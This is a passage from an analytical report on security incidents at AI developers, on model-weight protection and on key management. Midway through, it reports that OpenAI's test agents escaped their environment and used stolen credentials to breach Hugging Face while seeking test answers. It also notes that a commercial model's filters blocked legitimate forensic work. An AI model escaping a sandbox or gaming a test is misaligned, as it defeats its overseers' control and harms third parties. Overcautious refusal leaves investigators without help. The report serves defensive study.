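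The theft of an API key is also much easier to notice than the theft of model weights. A company whose key is stolen gets a bill for someone else's use, while a developer whose weights are copied still has the weights, and nothing stops working. This may be part of the reason the record contains many stolen keys but no stolen frontier weights.

Thefts can also become public long after they happen. In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI says the intruder reached only Slack channels that were open to the whole company. The public learned of the break-in from the press more than a year later. Similarly, a theft from a developer in the summer of 2026 might not become public until 2028.

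### The engineer who copied Google's designs

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer for its AI data centres. From 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account, according to the indictment described in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced four charges of trade-secret theft in March 2024. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, and at trial they presented evidence about more than 2,000 pages.

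The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer. Silicon Valley Daily's *Google Engineer Charged With Sending AI Secrets to China* (2024) singles out the system that assigns work to the chips, which the indictment calls the "brain" of the data centres. The charges didn't involve model weights. A rival couldn't have used these files to run Google's models, but they could have saved it years in building machines to train its own. Ding had founded a company in China that proposed to build such machines, and one of its documents said of Google's platform, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

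Ding's job gave him access to confidential material, so he didn't need to steal a credential. McConnell (2026) points out in *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* that insiders like him use routine logins and approved tools, so a company has to monitor how people use their access as well as control who gets it.

He also made the copying hard to spot. Prosecutors said he pasted the contents into a note-taking app, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. Software that recognises confidential files by their hashes would miss these new PDFs. Uploads from Google's offices to Google's own cloud service may not have looked odd either.

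The output caps that RAND recommends for weights wouldn't have done much to stop Ding. Size helps protect a terabyte of weights, but design documents are much smaller. At about 3 KB of text per page, 2,000 pages come to 6 MB, which would pass through a limit of 400 KB an hour in 15 hours. PDFs are larger than plain text, but Ding had nearly a year to get them out.

Google noticed some of the uploads in December 2023, about a year and a half after the first one. Ding told an internal investigator that he had wanted evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. Less than two weeks before he did leave, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer, according to the Justice Department. Google learned that he had pitched his company to investors in Beijing and alerted the FBI. CBS News' *U.S. charges Chinese national with stealing AI trade secrets from Google* quotes a spokesperson who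 credits Google's "strict safeguards" and quick referral. The referral does seem to have been quick, but monitoring that takes eighteen months to detect uploads mainly helps with prosecution.

Prosecutors also said that Ding had a colleague scan his access badge at the office while he was in China, so the building's records showed him at work in California. Access logs record which credential someone used, but investigators need other evidence, such as camera footage, to tell who used it.

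A jury convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes him as saying the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended at the time that he would benefit the Chinese government.

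On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort". Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Subject to the appeal, the courts have established that he stole the files, but not that he did so for a government.

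McConnell mentions a second case involving Google insiders, *United States v. Ghandali*, which was at the indictment stage in March 2026. Google reported this case to the authorities too. Prosecutors can only charge insiders who get caught, so these cases are better evidence of Google's willingness to report theft than of whether it has more dishonest employees than its rivals.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

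On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at the company, on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting or trying to intercept conversations, a charge that carries up to five years in prison. He had worked there since July 2025, according to ANI's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device*.

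The case against him is still an allegation. The complaint says that cameras recorded him on several days near the room, which he had no permission to enter, and that on 5 October he went in and checked behind the television. Security staff say they found a second recorder in his bag later that day. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* notes that the authorities haven't publicly established that any recording reached a foreign government or that the Saudi government was involved. According to The Indian Express, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture.

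If the complaint is right, the two kinds of access that mattered were being able to walk around the building and being able to use an internal AI tool that helps employees find documents. Neither involved the weights. He allegedly used the tool to look up meeting rooms, executives' whereabouts and which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

Calendar entries and room numbers are harmless individually, and a company may reasonably let every engineer see them, but a tool that can search all of them at once makes it easy to assemble a plan. Developers should therefore give such tools access to less than everything an employee could find by hand, or at least look for searches unrelated to the employee's job. The recorder seems to have been discovered when somebody looked behind the television, about two days after it was placed there, and the tool's records apparently helped investigators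 afterwards.

### Warnings from OpenAI's staff

Some former employees weren't surprised by the arrest. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told The Indian Express about years of internal complaints. OpenAI kept most of its code in one large repository, so anyone with access to it could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. It also kept much of its research documentation in Slack and on GitHub. Three people added that OpenAI hadn't regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers test new models, even though employees often modified these tools.

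A single large code store lets engineers reuse each other's work and fix a bug everywhere at once. Its size also used to give some protection, because an intruder would have had trouble finding anything. AI agents can now read through that much material, so a developer can't rely on size to hide its secrets.

OpenAI disputes part of this account. It says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, has restricted access to sensitive research, and now reviews its internal tools regularly. One person said that in August the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure.

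The critics are anonymous and some have left, so they may be describing an older OpenAI. But the company's reply that it now reviews its tools is consistent with the critics' claim that it didn't before, and nobody seems to deny that the main code store was widely readable. The disagreement is mostly about how much of the store's contents still matters. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". That may be unfair to OpenAI in particular, but the pressure is real, since each separate store takes time to set up and slows somebody down.

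### A forum login that opened the code

In July, three researchers from Hacktron AI broke into OpenAI through its public discussion forum, which runs on software from another company, Discourse. According to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, they used an AI model to exploit a flaw in that software and reached the tokens that keep forum users logged in. To their surprise, the tokens also worked on ChatGPT. Some belonged to OpenAI employees whose ChatGPT accounts were connected to the company's code.

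A token meant only for posting on a supplier's web forum apparently provided a way to reach OpenAI's algorithms. It worked much like a single credential that gives access to every layer, though nobody had designed it to. OpenAI's engineers could have protected the code store well and still lost its contents, because the weak points were the forum and the link between two login systems.

OpenAI narrowed what the forum tokens can do and revoked the affected ones, which is the right fix. In its own review, the company found only "limited reads" of data about private code repositories and of code changes. The researchers stopped once they saw that they could reach sensitive data, so we can't tell from their case how far a thief would have got.

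One control did work, which was that the researchers could read the code and propose changes but couldn't alter it unless someone accepted them. To prove what they had done, they proposed a change to a documentation file, and nobody accepted it.

### An intruder in Anthropic's business software

Cathedral, a security start-up, got into Anthropic through business software that Anthropic buys from other companies, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Its researchers first spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. They then used AI agents to attack the suppliers' programs and found a way in within 12 hours. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, including messages about Anthropic's most advanced models.

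Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said Cathedral had not reached source code, weights or users' conversations. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day. Inc. Russia, citing The Washington Post, reports that Anthropic switched off the affected services until their makers confirmed they had fixed the flaws.

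If Anthropic's account is complete, separation kept an intruder with access to several business systems from reaching the weights. Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about the rest. Anthropic says that Cathedral exaggerated the danger and broke the rules of its bug-reporting programme by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it minimised its access to data. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have handled its software suppliers better.

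Messages about unreleased models can be valuable even without the weights. They could also help a thief choose which employee to bribe or which server to attack next.

### Using Mythos through a contractor

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 only to selected companies and non-profits, because the model is very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. A small group of unauthorized people also used it. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, which relays Bloomberg, someone who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors used their existing access to some of Anthropic's services to reach Mythos and let colleagues in.

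The group reportedly guessed the model's online location from the way Anthropic had named earlier models, which it had learned from a breach at Mercor, a recruitment company that works for AI developers. A hard-to-guess address can keep out curious visitors, but it isn't a credential. The serving stack should have checked whether this contractor was allowed to use this model. Either it made no such check or the contractor's permission was too broad, but the published account doesn't show which.

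The group reportedly asked only for simple things, such as websites, to avoid attracting attention. Software that screens requests for abuse would not have flagged these. Only an authorisation check can detect an unauthorised user who makes no abusive requests.

No report suggests that the group copied the weights, so Anthropic could end the misuse by revoking the contractor's access. It is less certain that the group could reach other unreleased models, as claimed, or that its actions were as innocent as it described.

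Mercor's attackers got in through LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to models from different companies. In another case this year, an attacker exploited a flaw in a customer's LiteLLM gateway, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). A gateway like this usually holds a company's keys to several AI services, so a company that buys from three model makers to avoid depending on one may still have the keys to all three stolen through a single program.

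### Two breaches at a model host

Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, discovered a breach on 6 October 2026 and had another later that month (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). In the first, a criminal group stole billing information and "secrets", meaning credentials that give people or programs access to other systems. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, says that the attackers used the company's internal credentials to access customers' accounts.

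In the second breach, the attackers got in through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. They reached Fireworks' development machines and ran their own program, which exposed more customer data. Keeping customer data off machines used for experiments can limit this kind of damage, as can using separate keys for each environment.

UNN also says the attackers could access partly built AI models. This may be the closest thing to a theft of weights on the public record. "Partly built" could mean snapshots from a customer's training run, or just configuration files, and the attackers may not have copied what they could access. Greig reports only that they got datasets and other "AI-related data", which he seems to connect with the second breach, while UNN mentions them in connection with the first. Even if the attackers did copy weights, nothing suggests that these included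 a frontier developer's model.

Notion, which makes software for organising work, used Fireworks to run some of its AI features. Fireworks told Notion about the incident on 2 November, and Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted its data there. Four days later, Notion learned that the attackers might already have reached its customers' data.

### The trade in stolen access

Far more thieves steal the use of a model than the model itself. In what security researchers call LLMjacking, a criminal obtains a company's API key or cloud account and runs models on it or sells the access to others, leaving the company to pay. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group with Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, draws on cases in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region. Some victims incurred more than $100,000 in charges in one day, and some lost up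 to $1 million before they cut off the thieves.

The thieves most often started with a stolen cloud credential, such as a service account key, a token for a code-sharing site or a token from a logged-in session. A session token bypasses passwords and hardware security keys because its owner has already passed those checks. One group collected API keys that people had accidentally published with their code, and tested them with requests too small to set off the victims' security alerts. An alert when a key is first used from a new place might catch such tests.

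Some criminals specialize in breaking in, and others run services that pool stolen keys and sell subscriptions. One service, Jet Night, charged about $60 a month for unlimited use, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. A supplier to Jet Night used one victim's keys to make more than 500,000 requests in less than eight hours, which cost the victim almost $1 million. At that rate, about $125,000 an hour, a hard spending limit of $10,000 a day would have ended the theft after about five minutes.

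Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims found the thefts and revoked their keys, Google thinks. Revocation therefore appears to work, but sellers have adapted to it. LB.ua, relaying the Financial Times, reports discounts of up to 97%, which would bring a $200 monthly subscription down to $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider blocks the first account, and a thief with many keys loses little when one is revoked.

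The trade in stolen AI accounts seems to be growing. A Google adviser quoted in Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026) says that his team saw only a few incidents at the start of the year and now sees a whole ecosystem. Average prices for AI accounts on underground forums more than doubled in 2026. This suggests that demand is growing faster than supply, though prices may also have risen because more of the accounts on sale belong to companies, and buyers pay more for those than for private accounts.

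Google sells cloud security and sees mostly its own clients' worst cases, so its figures don't show what a typical theft costs. Symantec's decoy gives some independent support. Help Net Security reported that tens of thousands of different addresses contacted the decoy. The attack program that the decoy captured had instructions to look for more API keys wherever it broke in, so each theft can supply the credentials for the next.

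Some hijackers break into a company's cloud servers and use the computing power to run their own models, which leaves no trace with any AI provider. Google's chief analyst told the Financial Times that a Chinese espionage group had done this in one case. Such activity is consistent with Google's earlier statement that it hadn't seen state-linked groups attack frontier models, because running one's own model on hijacked servers isn't an attack on a frontier model.

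### When the intruder is an AI agent

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The agents being tested escaped the test environment and used stolen credentials while breaking into Hugging Face, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. They were looking for the answers to the test. The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent* reports that the breach exposed internal datasets and service credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered the public models it hosts. Tampering would have been a serious danger because other companies download and run those models.

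The agents also got into accounts elsewhere. OpenAI said its models had found and used credentials that their owners had left publicly exposed, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the agents accessed four accounts on four services and that OpenAI promised to notify the owners. OpenAI (2026) had outside security advisers check its understanding of what the agents did on its own network and elsewhere.

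A developer can keep its own credentials away from a test agent, but if a stranger has left a password on a public page, only the stranger can revoke it, and somebody has to tell them first. The developer therefore has to keep the agent from reaching outside systems where such a password would work. It should also treat any credential the agent finds as stolen, even if the agent never used it, because the agent's logs now contain a copy.

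OpenAI responded first by promising strict controls on this kind of testing while it and others repaired the flaws. It also brought Hugging Face into a programme that gives defenders access to its more capable models. These measures make another escape less likely, but they don't limit what an escaped agent could do with a working credential. To limit that, account owners need credentials that expire quickly and each give access to only one resource.

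Hugging Face caught the intrusion because its software looked for unusual patterns across its server logs, but the attack still ran over a weekend. Art Gilliland, who runs the identity-security company Delinea, told ITPro that companies should ask whether anyone would notice an agent misusing its access in time to cut it off. His firm sells products for this, but it's a good question. Companies usually won't notice in time to stop a thief who can copy a data key in a second.

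Investigators then had to review more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried a commercial AI model, but its safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to a freely available model on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the attackers' logs inside the company. A developer should choose and test a model for this work in advance, and should revoke every credential that appears in the logs before anyone reads them.

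## When a central key is stolen or lost

AI companies have published very little about failures of their own key systems. Other organisations have had important keys stolen or have locked themselves out, and enough is known about several of these cases to learn from them. None of these organisations was protecting model weights, so the lessons from each case apply only partly here.

### The Microsoft key that opened every mailbox

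In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators tie to the Chinese government, broke into the email of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), written by a panel of American officials and industry experts.

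The group had one of Microsoft's signing keys. When a user logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a signed token, and the mail service lets in anyone whose token has a valid signature. With the key, the group could sign its own token for any user, so it didn't need anyone's password.

Microsoft created this key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but it still worked more than two years after that date. Staff replaced the signing keys for consumer accounts by hand. After a major outage linked to that process in 2021, they stopped replacing the keys altogether to avoid another outage. Microsoft also had no alarm to alert staff to the age of its active keys.

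The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail. Microsoft had separate signing keys for businesses and governments, but at customers' request it had started publishing both sets of keys in one place. It hadn't properly updated its token-checking software to tell the two sets apart, so its mail service, Exchange Online, accepted the consumer key for business accounts too. The group could open essentially any mailbox on the service.

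The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. The department had paid for a premium licence that included a log of every time a program opened a mailbox. Its analysts had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alert when an unfamiliar program did so. The rule had given false alarms before, but when it produced several alerts on 16 June, the analysts investigated and called Microsoft. The Commerce Department had a cheaper licence without this log. Microsoft turned the logging on for it afterwards, but had not collected the earlier records.

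Cancelling the key stopped the intruders and also helped the investigation. Microsoft's own systems no longer signed anything with it, so every new token with that signature had to come from the intruders. A developer that retires a key should keep watching for attempts to use it.

Microsoft never found out how or when the group got the key. It tested 46 hypotheses, including that the group had a quantum computer. In September 2023 it said that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory that a computer saves when the program fails. It soon realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key but didn't correct the statement until March 2024. The same group had broken into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 through the laptop of an engineer from a company Microsoft had bought. Microsoft suspects a connection to the key theft but has no direct evidence.

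Without knowing how the key was stolen, nobody can say which control would have prevented the theft. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends two measures that could have limited the damage, which are replacing signing keys automatically and often, such as monthly, and giving each customer a separate key. With separate keys, and a check that each key was used only for its own customer, the thieves would have needed 22 keys to read the mail of 22 organisations. Monthly replacement would have made a key stolen in 2021 useless long before 2023, unless the thieves could still get into the place where Microsoft kept the new keys.

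The panel also wants providers to keep records of access to a key for as long as it is in use and at least two years afterwards. The minimum is about nine years of records for a key in use from 2016 to 2023, and 25 months for a key used for one month.

An AI developer's closest equivalent is the key that signs workload identities. A thief with this key could sign a document identifying their own program as the production model loader, and a KMS that relied on that document would release the data keys. Making identities expire quickly wouldn't help, because the thief could sign a new one every few minutes.

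The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that systems record every token they issue and reject any token that isn't in the records. Google already does this as far as it can. A KMS could check workload identities in the same way, but then no server could load a model while the database of issued identities was down. Microsoft could shut the thieves out of its customers' mailboxes by cancelling one key, but cancelling a key wouldn't stop thieves from using a developer's weights once they had taken them.

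### Four engineers with the keys to LastPass's backups

LastPass makes a password manager, a program that stores a customer's passwords in an encrypted vault. In August 2022 an attacker broke into its development systems and took some encrypted credentials. According to My TechDecisions, the keys to decrypt them were only in a secured system that coordinated backups and in restricted folders in LastPass's own corporate vault. Four engineers could open those folders.

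The attacker targeted one of the four engineers because of the security controls around LastPass's data centres, LastPass said in a statement quoted by Computer Weekly. The attacker used a security flaw in a media program on the engineer's home computer to install software that recorded keystrokes. The engineer logged in with multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity in addition to a password), and the attacker captured the master password as the engineer typed it, according to TechTarget's *LastPass breach tied to hack of engineer's home computer*.

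The attacker then exported the vault's contents, including the keys to the company's backups in Amazon's cloud. According to NetSec.news' *LastPass Says DevOps Engineer’s Home Computer was Hacked*, this second attack lasted 75 days, from 12 August to 26 October. LastPass didn't notice at first because the attacker was using valid credentials. Amazon's monitoring raised alerts when the attacker tried actions that those credentials didn't allow.

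Palant (2023) notes in *LastPass breach update* that LastPass kept the keys for downloading its backups in the same vault as the keys for decrypting them. Encryption was meant to protect the backups if someone got into the cloud storage, but one master password gave access to both kinds of key. Four engineers could open the vault, and an attacker needed to compromise only one of them (a 1-of-4 quorum), so each additional engineer gave the attacker another home computer to try.

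If LastPass had required a second engineer's approval to open the folders, the attacker would have had to compromise two people. LastPass could also have kept the decryption key in an HSM. An attacker with the engineer's login could still have used the HSM to decrypt backups, but only until LastPass noticed and refused further requests.

Each customer's master password also protects the sensitive parts of their vault. Computer Weekly notes that LastPass never knows that password, so a thief has to guess it. Businesses had less protection. Dark Reading's *LastPass DevOps Engineer Targeted for Cloud Decryption Keys in Latest Breach Revelation* (2023) reports that the attacker also got the key to a database of multi-factor and federation information, which companies use to connect their own login systems to LastPass. Palant warned that the attackers might be able to decrypt company data without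 guessing any master passwords.

The LastPass case applies to AI companies better than most. An AI developer may also keep encrypted backups in rented storage and let a few engineers use the keys. But customers don't hold a second key to the model's weights, as they do to their LastPass vaults, so a thief with the same access as LastPass's attacker would have the whole model decrypted.

### Google's locked safes

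Measures that protect a key from theft can also lock out its owner. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how this happened at Google on 27 September 2012. Google kept secrets such as the WiFi password for its commuter buses in an internal password manager. The transport team emailed thousands of employees that this password had changed, and so many looked it up that the password manager stopped responding. Google's systems sent the traffic to a second copy, which failed in the same way.

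The engineer on call had never dealt with a failure of this program, because it hadn't had one in five years. After that:

1. The engineer tried to restart it, and found that a restart needed a smart card for an HSM. Google kept the cards in safes at several offices, but not at the engineer's.
2. A colleague in Australia went to the safe there and couldn't open it, because the combination was in the password manager.
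3. A colleague in California had memorised the combination to another safe and got a card out, but the card produced an error.
4. The Australian team drilled their safe open, which took an hour. Their card produced the same error.
5. After another hour, someone realised that the cards were upside down in the reader. A green light had suggested that they were in correctly.

The engineers needed the card to start the password manager, which held the combination to the card's safe. A paper copy of the combination in another secure place would have helped. More cards in more safes wouldn't have helped if all the combinations were stored in the same place. One practice restart would probably have revealed both the missing combination and the misleading light.

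Not much depended on the bus WiFi, and an AI developer would presumably take more care with the system that unlocks its models. But systems often become important without anyone planning it. Google built its own system for a small group of administrators, and by 2012 thousands of people were using it.

A few months later, a Google team introduced a wrong address for the servers that authenticate requests to its APIs. Google (2013) reported that its servers hung while trying to find the address, and that its internal monitoring systems hung too because they made the same call. A program that monitors a key system shouldn't depend on that system.

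### Facebook's missing network

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. Santosh Janardhan, Facebook's head of infrastructure, explained the next day that engineers doing routine maintenance had issued a command to measure spare capacity on the network linking its data centres, and had accidentally disconnected all of them. A tool that should have blocked the command had a bug. Facebook's domain-name servers, which tell other computers where to find it, then withdrew themselves from the internet because they could no longer reach the data centres.

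The repair was simple, but the engineers couldn't get to the equipment. Their normal network and the separate emergency network were both down, and the failure of the domain-name servers had broken many internal tools. The company sent people to the data centres, but they lost more time there because the company had made the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to change, even with physical access.

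The engineers had no way to present their credentials, although no key had been lost and the credentials were valid throughout. Separate keys for each system would have made no difference. The engineers needed an emergency connection that shared nothing with the main network, and a way to prove their identity at the door that depended on neither the network nor the emergency connection.

Janardhan thought slower recovery from a rare event was worth accepting for tighter security every day. That seems right for a social network, and more so for a company guarding weights it can't get back once they're stolen. He also said Facebook's drills had helped it restore services safely, without a sudden surge in power use. Facebook had practised losing a data centre or a whole region, but never the network between them.

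### An election that nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research holds its elections online with Helios, which encrypts each vote and combines the encrypted votes into an encrypted total. Three trustees then use their separate keys to decrypt the total. In 2025 the association required all three keys, so that no two trustees could collude to read how people had voted.

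After voting closed in November, one trustee was found to have permanently lost his key, which the association attributed to an honest mistake. The other two trustees could not recover the result without it. The association reran the election, which took about a month, and said that in future any two of the three trustees would be able to recover the result. It also promised trustees written instructions on keeping their keys safe.

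The people who ran the election were experts in the mathematics of quorums, and the encryption worked as designed. But they mistakenly worried more about dishonest trustees than careless ones. A 2-of-3 quorum would have saved the election, although it would also have let two dishonest trustees read the votes. With either quorum, the association could have asked each trustee to decrypt a dummy vote before voting opened and again halfway through. If this test had revealed a missing key, members could have started voting again sooner.

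Voting again took each member only a few minutes, but a developer that lost the key to its weights this way would have to retrain the model.

### The ceremonies for the internet's root key

The domain-name system translates names, such as website addresses, into the numbers that computers use to reach them. Its operators can sign these answers to stop attackers from forging them. A key higher in the system authenticates each signing key below it, up to a single root key on which all the others depend. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, has managed the root key since 2010, and no theft or loss of it is publicly known.

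ICANN keeps copies of the key in HSMs at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. It normally uses the key four times a year, at ceremonies that alternate between the sites. These people take part:

| Role | What they hold or do |
|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | Follows a published script, step by step |
| Two safe controllers | Each open one safe: one contains the HSMs, the other the smart cards |
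| Crypto officers, seven for each site | Each keep the metal key to a deposit box that contains their cards; the HSM needs cards from three of them |
| Recovery share holders, seven in all | Keep cards away from both sites; any five can unlock the backup of the root key |
| Witnesses and auditors | Check each step and record when it happened |

The crypto officers and recovery share holders are volunteers from the internet community in various countries who don't work for ICANN. ICANN streams the ceremonies live and publishes the scripts, recordings and logs, so outsiders can check that the HSM signed only what it was supposed to.

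At each ceremony, the root key signs the working keys that another company, Verisign, will use during the next quarter. Verisign signs the daily changes to the root zone with those keys, so the root key can be unavailable for weeks without affecting internet users.

ICANN needed that margin in February 2020, when staff preparing for a ceremony found that the lock on one of the safes had broken. They postponed the ceremony for a few days and had the safe drilled open. The signatures were for the quarter starting in April, so they still had about six weeks to spare. Google also had to drill open a safe, but its password manager was down the whole time.

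Two months later, the pandemic stopped most crypto officers from travelling. ISACA's *Why Cryptographic Infrastructures Require High Availability* (2020) lists mass staff absence among the events that a key system has to survive. Officers sent ICANN the metal keys to their deposit boxes, sealed in tamper-evident bags, and watched by video while its staff used the cards. The ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of three so that the arrangement would not have to be repeated soon. For a short time, ICANN's staff had everything they needed to use the root key without the officers in the room, and cameras and outside witnesses were the main protection against unauthorised use.

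The same is true to some extent of any ceremony, since the officers' cards stay in ICANN's building and a drill can open a deposit box. The scheme is therefore weaker against a dishonest ICANN than the 3-of-7 quorum suggests, but an officer who loses a metal key hasn't destroyed anything. The scheme still depends on ICANN, which runs both sites and employs the people who open the safes.

A developer could use a ceremony like this for its root key, the key that signs approved software and the backup key to its most valuable model. It couldn't hold one every time a server loads the weights, but it could copy the division of work by using a rarely used key to authorise working keys for a limited period. Holding four ceremonies a year would also give staff 20 rehearsals in five years, compared with none for Google's password manager.

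### Restarting a model when the key system is down

Suppose a developer runs a model on 1,000 servers, 20 of which restart on a normal day. If its KMS fails for six hours, about five servers will restart and be unable to load the model. The other 995 already have the weights in memory, so customers may not notice. If the power fails but the KMS stays up, all 1,000 servers can load the model again when the power returns. If both fail, no server can load the model until the KMS is back. This may well happen if the servers and the KMS share a building, an electricity supply or a network.

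*Foreword by Michael Wildpaner* says that widespread encryption and frequent key rotation make key management an extra dependency of any system that handles sensitive data. The key management system (KMS) has dependencies too. For example, its administrators may log in through a service that runs on servers whose disks the KMS has to unlock. The developer should write down everything needed to start the KMS from nothing and look for loops like this. The smart cards, safe combinations, instructions and telephone numbers have to be kept where people can reach them when every computer in the company is off, and the doors have to open without the network.

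The developer can choose among several ways to release keys while the main KMS is unavailable:

| Way to restart | What it needs | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| A second KMS in another region | A working long-distance connection | A second place from which to steal the wrapping key |
| An HSM at each site with permission to release keys for, say, 48 hours | Local power and a clock that an intruder can't reset | A cut-off site can go on releasing a revoked key for up to 48 hours |
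| A quorum of people with smart cards | Enough holders who can get to the site | Hours of delay, and holders whom an attacker could deceive in the confusion |
| A readable copy of the weights on each server's disk | Nothing | Anyone who takes a disk has the model |

The last option gives up the protection the keys were meant to provide. Most developers would do well to use the local HSM for ordinary failures and the quorum if the HSM fails too. Each HSM should hold only the keys for the models at its site and should still require the usual checks of the requesting server. Otherwise an attacker could cut a site's network to get easier access to the keys. Google's guidance on designing for recovery says that the same protections apply whether the attacker is an employee or an outsider with stolen credentials.

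A second KMS must also withstand whatever stopped the first one. After a power failure, all 1,000 servers request their keys at once. If each server needs 256 data keys, as in the earlier example, the KMS has to unwrap 256,000 keys, which takes about eight and a half minutes at 500 a second. If the loading programs time out after one minute and start over, the KMS may never catch up, and a second KMS would be overwhelmed in the same way.

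The developer can avoid this by wrapping all 256 data keys with one model key and having the KMS unwrap only the model key. The 1,000 requests then take two seconds. A thief who got the model key could unwrap all the data keys, but the loading program already receives all of them, so the extra risk is small.

Systems also have to be restored in the right order. Networks and clocks come first, because a server with the wrong time will reject valid credentials. The KMS comes next, then the service that issues workload identities, since these identities last only minutes and will all have expired. The log store should be running before customers can use the model, or the developer will have no record of the period when its systems were furthest from normal.

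Servers can keep writing logs while the KMS is down if they encrypt the records with a public key. Investigators need the matching private key to read the records, but their access can wait.

Some outages will outlast all these arrangements, and somebody will then suggest loading the weights without the usual checks. Staying down is usually better than loading the weights this way. A service that earns $10 billion a year loses about $1.1 million an hour while it is down, or $7 million in an outage as long as Facebook's. That is less than a tenth of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train, and stolen weights can also cause harm beyond the financial loss. The decision is harder if hospitals or emergency services rely on the model, so a developer with such customers should arrange a less sensitive model for them to fall back on.

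A developer can only be sure that a restart will work by trying one. Rohatgi, in *Security at (Hyper) Scale*, says that services on which others depend need extremely high reliability, and treats a service's unused permitted downtime as a valuable resource. Every few months, a developer could use some of that downtime to switch off the KMS at one site, cut the power to a group of servers and ask an engineer who has never done a restart to bring them back.

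## What developers disclose and what outsiders can check

Outsiders have to judge a company's security largely from what it publishes, because they can't run tests such as switching off its KMS to see whether its servers restart. After the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks from their models. Such a policy should cover theft of the weights as well as misuse of the finished model.

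### How the frameworks scored

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated all twelve companies for SaferAI, a group that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria, drawn from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and explained each score. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

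| Area | Median | Score if one company adopted the best practice found anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks, including security | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis of risks | 17% | 39% |

A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, so most companies could do much better without inventing new practices.

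These scores measure written commitments rather than security. Stelling and colleagues didn't test whether companies keep their commitments, and a company with excellent security and a short policy would get a low score. The score for treatment of risks also covers filters against misuse, so a company could do well there without publishing anything about who may use its encryption keys.

The ratings are more useful for judging how far an outsider can hold a company to its commitments. Many of the frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, so their commitments are hard for a company to violate. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75%.

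Anthropic has since rewritten its framework, but the company had the top score, so it is still a good test of how much an outsider can learn from a developer that discloses more than most.

### The controls that Anthropic names

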